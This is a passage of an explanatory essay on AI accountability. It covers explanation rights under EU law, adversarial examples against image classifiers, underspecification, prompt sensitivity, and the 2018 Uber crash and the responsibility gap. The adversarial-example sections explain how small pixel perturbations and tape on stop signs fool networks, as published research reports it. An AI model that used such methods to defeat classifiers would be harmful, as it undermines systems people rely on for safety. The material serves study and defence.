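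Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that several explanations will often be more helpful than one. This seems essential if people are to use the explanations to contest decisions, because a lender that has to give only one can pick the one least likely to cause it trouble.

According to the 2017 paper, the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice has since decided otherwise, but the court's suggestion for credit profiles closely resembles the paper's proposal. A lender with a neural network could produce counterfactuals fairly cheaply. However, they would not include the "procedure and principles" behind a decision, and the court left national judges to decide whether such information is enough.

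### Why an institution might owe an explanation

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* argues that people have a moral right to an explanation, whether or not the law grants one. She treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. To justify such a limit, one has to show that it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

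Vredenburgh calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives to meet them, and challenge mistakes in applying them. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because he never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court. She applies the right only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private ones that control important goods. A single €10 phone contract may be too minor to qualify, but a credit score that also affects whether someone can get a loan is a better candidate.

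Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence that something has gone wrong. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that required a personality test and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. To see what is wrong with a test, a person first needs to know why the employer considers it relevant.

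She therefore asks institutions to explain to people their rules, the reasons for them, and what generally leads to success under them. The lender in the example would have to give this applicant a counterfactual, saying what would have changed the score, and also explain why it counts missed payments and what helps borrowers repay.

General rules are easier to provide than a detailed account of each case, and they can still expose mistakes. Vredenburgh describes an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and might be told to repay benefits she had been entitled to. Once people knew the method, they could recognise such errors without an explanation of their own case. Vredenburgh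 also wants institutions to provide free experts, since most people lack the time and knowledge to use explanations without help.

Vredenburgh's argument is harder to apply to neural networks, which may follow no rule that a person could state. She suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and checking that its outputs match the network's. Rudin's objection applies here, because the simpler model must sometimes be wrong about the network, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether her case is one of the exceptions. Vredenburgh accepts that some explanations will be rather abstract and inaccurate. She would allow this more readily where an institution hands out benefits. Where the stakes are high and it distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid opaque procedures that prevent people from learning how to meet the rules. The Court of Justice did not go so far, but its refusal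 to accept complexity as an excuse may have a similar effect, because a company that cannot explain its network would seem to break the law by using it for such decisions.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

*No right to an explanation*, a direct reply to arguments like Vredenburgh's, denies that people have such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) mainly examines the claim that people are entitled to have a human decide their case. He considers four grounds for it, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and offering their own reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. He instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect privacy, equality and fair procedure. He would not allow machines to make decisions that require moral judgment,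 or to predict something for which no good measure exists.

A risk score is calibrated if its predictions match what happens. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 10% risk of not paying, and only 50 fail to pay. The predicted risk is twice the actual rate. Even if every applicant received a true explanation of her score, none could detect the error from it. Someone has to compare the predictions with the results for the whole group, which is the kind of check Huq's right would require.

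Now suppose that the model is well calibrated, but the company has confused the files of ten of the 1,000 applicants with those of other people. The ten have a true risk of not paying of 2%. The expected number of people who fail to pay falls from 100 to 99.2, a difference too small for a test of calibration to detect. Each of the ten may still lose a contract because of a stranger's record, and an explanation that mentions unfamiliar debts would alert them to the mistake. CK's complaint was closer to this case, because she had reason to think that something was wrong with her own assessment and could not have found out what it was from statistics about other customers.

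The two rights therefore protect people from different errors, so having one is no reason to give up the other. Huq also limits his argument to state decisions, whereas CK was dealing with private companies.

An essay in the magazine Psyche defends the calibration approach by objecting to individual appeals. If wealthy parents are the ones who challenge their children's low grades, and the officials who hear them give way too easily, appeals will make the grades less accurate overall. This is a real danger under those conditions. Vredenburgh's free experts would make it easier for poorer people to appeal, but they would not make the officials more careful.

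### Are human decision-makers any clearer?

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that society should not require a machine to reveal its inner workings if it accepts reasons that judges and bank clerks may have constructed after making their decisions. Müller tries to answer this charge of a double standard.

The objection is good against anyone who demands a complete account of a network's calculations. It is weaker against Vredenburgh, who applies the same requirement to human bureaucracies. She asks for the institution's rules and its grounds for them, which a bank can supply without knowing what a clerk was thinking. The Court of Justice also asked for less than a full account of the calculation.

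The law treats machines differently from people, since the right that CK relied on concerns automated decisions. A clerk who had refused her on a hunch would not have owed her the same explanation. One justification is that a clerk's prejudice affects the customers he meets, while a fault in a credit agency's model can affect a person's applications to every company that buys its scores. Another is that a model is much easier to test. A bank can run the same application a thousand times with different addresses, but it cannot ask a clerk to forget an applicant and judge her again. It seems fair to require a fuller explanation where one is easier to provide.

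According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Huq sees no reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless machine errors are harder to correct. He would rather improve the machines than replace them with humans. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that machines should decide because human judgment is flawed. They hold that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their view is persuasive for a prison sentence, where mercy may matter, but much less so for a €10 phone contract. An applicant gains little from a human decision if the clerk is less accurate than the model and equally unable to explain the refusal.

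### Where EU law stands

Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Court of Justice applied it in 2025, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

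In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily when deciding whether to deal with someone. This largely prevents a credit agency from arguing that it only calculates the score and that its customer makes the decision. The applicant can then seek an explanation from the agency, which knows how it calculated the score. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let companies automate decisions necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them. Both judgments predate that proposal.

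Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where EU law doesn't already provide it. In a case like CK's, the request would go to the phone operator, not the credit agency.

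Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but those duties are in a different chapter, so their postponement does not by itself determine when an applicant can rely on Article 86.

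## An image classifier fooled by changes no one can see

A lender can search for the smallest change to an application that would turn a refusal into an acceptance. In 2013, researchers from Google, Facebook and two universities ran a similar search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network mislabel it. For photographs, the change was too small for a person to see.

### Ostriches and a gibbon

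Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed categories. They kept the weights constant and adjusted the pixels to minimise

c × (size of the change) + (error for the chosen wrong label)

As in the lender's search, they tried different values of c to find the smallest change that worked.

In one experiment, researchers made AlexNet, a well-known classifier, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" by slightly altering their pixels. The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), which is less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital picture. The researchers called the altered pictures *adversarial examples*.

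Szegedy and colleagues' work on handwritten digits shows why ordinary tests miss such pictures. One network misread only 1.54% of held-out digits, but crafted changes averaging about 0.06 made it misread every digit. Random noise 16 times as strong made digits almost unreadable for people, yet accuracy was still 51%. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" near ordinary pictures, which a random search rarely finds.

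Other networks also misread the digits crafted against this one. A smaller network misread 20.3% of them, but it misread no digits altered with random noise 50% stronger than the crafted changes. The vulnerability is therefore not just an accident of one network's weights.

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence (the probability it gave to that label). After a change no larger than the smallest step an ordinary digital picture can record, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). A user who accepted only high-confidence answers would therefore have accepted the wrong label instead of the correct one.

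### How a thousand tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the weighted sum that each unit computes. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.1. Someone raises each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the sum on average, so 1,000 changes add 1.0. If the sum was −0.5, it becomes 0.5, and the output of the sigmoid function rises from 0.378 to 0.622, which is enough to change a "no" into a "yes".

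Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the sum by only about 0.03 if every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. The gap between the worst change and a random one grows with the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the worst change would move the sum by 100 and a random one by about 0.3.

Goodfellow and colleagues used backpropagation to find the worst direction for a whole network, calculating how the error changes with each pixel instead of each weight. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. This method takes little computation, and it made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were much larger than in the panda picture, but people could still read the digits.

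Neural networks share this weakness with logistic regression, the readable kind of model that the pneumonia researchers also tried. A logistic regression model distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and the same attack raised this to 99%. A readable model can therefore still respond absurdly to a picture its makers never considered. Its owner can calculate the worst possible shift in its score from the sum of the absolute values of its weights, but this calculation is much harder for a network with many layers.

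An obvious remedy is to add adversarial examples to the training data. This reduced the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network still made more than 20 times as many mistakes on them as on ordinary digits. Training with random noise hardly helped. Researchers have since developed many other attacks and defences, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the problem affects most networks of a type widely used for images.

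There is also evidence against the linear explanation, which assumes that a network's output changes roughly in proportion to how far the picture has moved towards the adversarial example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in that direction than in random ones. Small effects can still add up when the change isn't perfectly linear, but that doesn't by itself explain why training produces such vulnerable weights.

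### Patterns that are real but fragile

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that classifiers can be fooled in this way because photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict the label. Training favours any pattern that reduces errors, whether it is the shape of an ear or a barely measurable texture. An attacker can therefore alter the texture so that it indicates a different label, while leaving the ear as it was.

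They tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For each training picture, they chose a new category at random, altered the picture slightly until a normally trained network put it in that category, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, with obvious dogs marked as cats. Yet a new network trained on it labelled 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained on the original pictures scored 95.3%.

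In a harder version, the new label depended on the original category, so that all images of dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that relied on visible features would learn to label real dogs as cats. The trained network still scored 43.7% on the ordinary test, so it must have learned something useful from the invisible changes.

This account also explains why the same adversarial example can fool different networks, since networks trained on similar pictures will learn similar faint patterns. And if a network's output depends on patterns that people cannot perceive, an explanation of that output in terms of ears and fur may be easy to understand but wrong.

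Later work has questioned how much the account explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether the fragile patterns are as useful as visible ones. If they are, a network should be able to learn good general descriptions of pictures from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use fragile patterns from those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that other causes were possible. A mixture of causes seems most likely, and it would make repair harder, because retraining might remove a blind spot but the new network would probably learn the fragile patterns again.

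According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the same altered images can also fool people who see them only briefly. A person can usually look again, but GoogLeNet would have misclassified the altered panda image again if it had processed it a second time.

### Fifty networks that passed the same test

Networks can behave unexpectedly even when nobody is trying to deceive them, for example on pictures that are blurred or taken in an unusual place. A good test score may not show which networks will do this.

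This happens partly because the training examples do not determine what the network should learn. Suppose its output is w₁ × shape + w₂ × background, and the two inputs are equal in every training picture. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give the same outputs. But if a later picture has a shape value of 1 and a background value of 0, a network with weights 1 and 0 outputs 1, while one with weights 0 and 1 outputs 0. Both networks would give the same outputs on any held-out test from the original source, because the two inputs are equal there too.

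D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many networks with equally good test scores. They trained 50 classifiers on the same photographs, changing only the seed (a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights). They tested all 50 on ordinary pictures and on altered or unusual ones.

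| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The low averages show that all the networks performed badly after some changes to the pictures. The last column shows the underspecification. On pixelated pictures, a network one standard deviation above the average would score 22.1% and a network one standard deviation below it would score 17.3%, although their ordinary scores would be almost identical. Within this group, the researchers could infer little or nothing about a network's score on pixelated pictures from its ordinary score.

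Networks with similar averages can also disagree about individual pictures. On average, pairs of the networks gave different labels to 16.0% of the ordinary pictures. They disagreed on 50.9% of the pictures of objects in unusual settings, compared with 24.5% of ordinary pictures from the same categories. Pairs of larger networks, first trained on a much bigger collection, did better but still disagreed on 25.3% of the unusual pictures.

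In the pneumonia records, asthma really did go with survival, so any accurate model of the records would tend to learn the same misleading pattern. Here, the same data can produce better and worse networks, and the ordinary test does not show which are which. D'Amour and colleagues found signs that makers can favour the better ones without losing ordinary accuracy, though to do so they have to know which changes to test for.

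The researchers found the same effect in medical networks intended for real use. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random start of the final training stage. The versions' AUC scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a difference this large was unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.007). A hospital therefore cannot tell from a version's standard test score how well it will work with a new type of camera.

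### The same question in other words

Language models have a similar problem, because two questions that mean the same thing to a person can be different inputs to the model. According to *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), small changes of wording can lead a model to give a different number or reverse its choice between two things. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats a model as a mathematical function and estimates how its output changes when its input shifts slightly. This approach resembles the linear account of adversarial pictures.

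Rewording the instructions can change which model looks best. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 20 models on 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million test instances, in which rewording changed both the scores and the ranking. It also cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B, but that model dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that even strong open models did much worse with the least favourable wording, which was often impossible to predict.

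A recent language model shows the same sensitivity on a creative task, where varied output does less harm than in a diagnosis. *AlienBench* (2026) asks language models to invent a creature from another planet and scores how far its structure departs from the familiar. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the standard instruction and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings that changed only the verb and the terms for the creature and the planet. It was the most sensitive model in the comparison, and each rewording produced only ten responses per model, so chance may account for some of the difference.

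Irrelevant text can also affect language models. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which unrelated material distracted models, or models used a fact less well when it appeared in a different place. These results are old, and newer models may do better.

Repeating the same question to a model does not reveal this sensitivity. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave language models identical genetic data and two similar instructions for choosing the most important genes. Each instruction gave highly stable results over repeated runs, but the two led to different selections. The instructions differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been legitimate. Still, a laboratory that used only one of them could easily assume that its answer was right because it was stable.

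### Consistent errors and random ones

A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so it can also give different answers to exactly the same question. This makes it useful to know how much of its error is consistent and how much is random.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 12, and another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first model's error is all *bias*, because its average answer is 2 too high. The second model's average answer is right, so its error is all *variance*, the spread of its answers around their average. In general,

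average squared error = bias² + variance

A third model that alternates between 10 and 14 has an average answer of 12, so its bias² is 4 and its variance is also 4. Half of its total error of 8 is random.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied versions of this formula to science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since overtaken. The random share of a model's error grew as the model took more steps of reasoning or action. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions a smaller share of their error was random. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed the same or grew with model size, though the trend was noisy.

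Critics disputed what these results mean. The paper calls the random share of error "incoherence". In the online discussion *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one critic objected that, by this definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. The researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for AI safety, but they defended the link between longer reasoning and less consistent errors.

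*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not prove the conclusion. The main comparison groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them, and harder questions tend to take longer. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In the longer attempts, a larger share of the error was random, although accuracy was about the same. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, since an attempt may be long because the reasoning has already gone wrong.

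Consistent and random errors need different remedies. A tester can find a consistent error and warn people about it. Random errors can't be predicted in a single case, but averaging several answers reduces them. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, the variance fell in proportion to group size, to about 3% of its original level for groups of 32. The bias, or consistent error, did not change. Averaging also helps little once a system has acted, for example by sending a payment or deleting a file.

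### Planning around a machine's decisions

Unpredictability is a moral problem partly because testing cannot rule out serious failures. The ordinary test missed the misclassified images that lie very close to Szegedy's digits, and a special test covers only the changes that someone has thought of. People who rely on a network therefore bear risks that its makers may be unable to describe to them. It can also be unclear who should be held responsible for an output that nobody foresaw, as in the 2018 Uber crash.

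Bostrom and Yudkowsky add a reason that would apply even if failures were rare. They argue that algorithms that take over social functions should be predictable to the people they govern, and compare this with the legal principle that judges follow earlier rulings. People need to know how a court will treat a contract before they sign it. An engineer might still find the principle strange, since it ties future decisions to old ones when better methods may be available. On this view, the law has to be stable enough for people to plan around, even if it does not produce the best result in every case.

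The invented lender with a points formula meets this need fairly well. An applicant who would pass with an income of 34 would also pass with 36 if nothing else changed. A neural network isn't guaranteed to work this way unless its makers build that in. It might accept her at 34 and refuse her at 36, so even a true explanation of one decision could be a poor guide to the next.

Precedent also requires courts to treat like cases alike. Two people might describe the same circumstances to a language model in different words and get different decisions. A lender that retrained its network with a new random seed might likewise refuse some people the old network would have accepted, even if the new one were no more accurate. The 16% disagreement between image classifiers is not an estimate of how often this would happen, because those networks chose among many categories and a lender's chooses between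 only two.

The analogy has limits. A network that is no longer being trained and makes no random choices always gives the same output for the same input, and no one can expect that consistency from a judge. The problem is with cases that are similar but not identical. A judge's published reasons help people work out how an earlier ruling applies to such cases, while a list of a network's past outputs may not. Predictability is also not enough, since a bank that always refused applicants from one district would be predictable but unfair.

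### Unpredictable moves and reliable results

A system can be unpredictable in its individual choices and still reliable overall. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not specify a move for every position because there are too many. If they had programmed only the moves they thought best, it would have played no better than they did. They could not predict its particular moves, but they could still be confident that those moves would tend to lead to a win.

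This is a good reply to anyone who demands that every output of a machine be predictable. It would be silly to reject a program that sorts holiday photographs because no one can say which one it will mislabel. For decisions with higher stakes, the reply depends on why people are confident in the overall result. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but insists that it is very safe. They think this may be the only kind of guarantee possible for a general intelligence that solves unforeseen problems, but they still want a way to tell a trustworthy assurance from mere hope.

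Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to be confident. The rules of chess are fixed, and the program used them to work out where its moves would lead. Confidence in an image classifier usually rests on its test score, but the 50 networks had nearly the same score and still behaved differently when the pictures changed. A long record in actual use is better evidence, though for robotaxis it is hard to say how much such a record proves.

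The reply is also weak when a few failures do most of the harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern in AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. Most of their failures are harmless, but some are catastrophic. Suppose 999 failures cost €10 each and one costs €1 million. Preventing half of the small failures would almost halve the failure rate but reduce the total loss by only about 0.5%. Users can't assume that more capable systems will solve this problem, because *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability.

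Average accuracy can mislead even more when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure. In one experiment described in the Communications of the ACM column, small squares of masking tape on a stop sign caused a network to classify it as a speed limit sign. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an airport luggage scanner that fails to recognise a pistol when a certain shape lies next to it. A smuggler who discovers that shape can use it every time, so the scanner's accuracy on ordinary luggage does not protect against this. Deep Blue's record is stronger evidence of reliability because Kasparov was trying to find its weaknesses.

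People affected by a machine's decisions are also entitled to more in lending or medicine than in chess. Kasparov had no right to know Deep Blue's next move, and unpredictability is an advantage in a game. A loan applicant, however, has to plan her life around the lender's decision. If the network rejects her because of a meaningless detail, its good overall record doesn't help her, because the correct decisions were about other people.

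## The 2018 Uber crash and the question of responsibility

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, called it the first recorded death involving a self-driving vehicle. The car's software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Philosophers had already argued that when a learning machine does something no one foresaw, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm.

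The crash is a good test of this argument because the evidence is so detailed. Most of it comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a US federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent others. It does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

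### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90. The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains how the label affected the system's prediction of the object's path. Most labels came with a likely "goal". A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. The system predicted the path by combining this goal with the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary.

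Whenever the system changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's tracking history. Suppose an object is 20 feet to the left of the car's lane, and a second later it is 16 feet away. It is approaching at 4 feet per second and will reach the lane in another four seconds. The second position alone is not enough to tell whether the object is moving.

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, and the system kept relabelling her:

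| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
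| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated the pedestrian as stationary each time it gave her a new label, because it then had no earlier positions to compare. When a label lasted for a moment, the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or bicycle would. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the system could no longer steer around her.

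A correct label might not have been enough. The system did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from their movement, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

### Why the car did not brake hard

When the system detected the emergency, it did not brake or warn the operator. Uber had programmed it to wait one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company said it was worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently.

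After that second, the system would brake hard only if braking hard could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. It sounded the alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds later.

The one-second wait may have mattered less than it seems. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching full braking would therefore have taken 7/5 = 1.4 seconds, but only 1.2 seconds remained. By this arithmetic, braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only to roughly 35 mph. The system had lost more valuable time in the preceding four seconds, when it was tracking Herzberg but failing to predict that she would cross.

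The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Meyer (2019), in Fortune, reports that the aim was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". According to the NTSB, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. However, a British research organisation repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

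### The operator

Uber relied on its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to prevent a crash if the system failed. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and up about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

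The agency also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. People tend to watch a machine less carefully the more reliable it is. Uber originally put two people in each car but removed the second a few months before the crash, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use between April 2017 and February 2018.

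The NTSB gave two further contributing factors. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona had done too little to oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

### What the car had learned and what engineers had written

The NTSB does not say how the system assigned its labels. They probably came from a trained neural network, because such networks commonly do this kind of recognition and the NTSB notes that developing automated driving relies on machine learning. Uber's safety engineers knew that recognition was a weak point. Slides by Uber's director of product safety engineering in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* list "perception uncertainty" and the difficulty of explaining AI among the safety challenges (Kenner, 2019).

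What the car did with the labels seems to have followed rules that engineers had written. Uber changed these rules after the crash:

| Rule at the time of the crash | Rule when testing resumed in December 2018 |
|---|---|
| Stop using tracking history when the label changes | Keep it |
| Never assume that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk means to cross | Treat crossing as a possible goal |
| Wait one second in an emergency | Do not wait |
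| Brake hard only if this can prevent the collision | Also brake hard to reduce its force |
| Build up braking by at most 5 metres per second cubed | Allow up to 20 |
| Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | Leave it on |

In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking in time to avoid her. Uber wrote this version knowing what had gone wrong, so its success is not surprising. The new software combined better recognition with better rules, so the simulation does not show whether either improvement alone would have been enough to avoid her.

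But the old rules would have been dangerous with almost any classifier. A network that briefly mislabels an object doesn't have to cause a crash if the rest of the system keeps a record of where the object was. Uber's engineers could have foreseen this danger without knowing which objects the network would mislabel.

### What happened in court

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest, so the case went to neighbouring Yavapai County (WAMC, 2019). In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), her office gave no further explanation. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

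Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). ABC15 reports that the plea deal would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

The only person convicted therefore had no say in the car's design. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. The term only partly fits Vasquez, because she could have stopped the car, and watching television was a serious failure to do her job. But prosecutors never tested in court whether Uber had been negligent in relying on one poorly supervised person to do a task that people are known to do badly.

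### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. His first premise is that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she controlled it. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.

His second premise is that ordinary machines meet this condition because their makers can say how they will behave. The maker transfers control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who uses a candle normally and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because explosions are not part of normal use.

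The third premise is that nobody can write such a manual for a learning machine. Its maker cannot tell from its weights what it has learned, and if it learns in use, its behaviour will change after it leaves the factory. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to improve. Knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best does not help, he says, because it does not guarantee that a particular lift will.

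His fourth premise is that users often cannot supervise such machines. The machine may be too fast, may have better information than they do, or may be used because no human expert is available.

So neither the maker nor the user has enough control to be responsible. Society could give up these machines, but Matthias considers this unrealistic because simpler ones cannot do the same work. If society keeps them, it must accept a responsibility gap until it finds a new moral and legal way to deal with the harm they cause.

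### Where the argument fits the crash badly

Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that change while in use. The NTSB describes one version of Uber's software running across the whole fleet of these Volvos, and nothing in its account suggests the car was learning as it drove. Uber had presumably settled the car's behaviour before the trip began.

The general danger was also foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators reported that people sometimes crossed outside crosswalks. The company trained its operators to watch for such people, yet its software did not treat crossing as a pedestrian's likely goal. Uber also expected the system to misjudge hazards, which is why it added the one-second wait.

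The fourth premise fails as well, because a supervisor was sitting in the car. Matthias mentions supervision by experts in a footnote but dismisses it as pointless, since people build such machines for situations where no expert is available. Test cars are different, and Uber's safety plan depended on the operator. But the company had given her a job that people do badly and had rarely checked whether she was doing it.

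The argument better fits the system's changing labels for Herzberg, whom it classified as a vehicle, then "other", then a bicycle. No one has publicly explained why it did so. If the labels came from a trained network, even its makers may be unable to say. If Uber had kept the tracking history, left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on and employed two attentive operators, and a strange sequence of labels had still led to a death, it would be much harder to name anyone who had done wrong.

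### Responsibility without control

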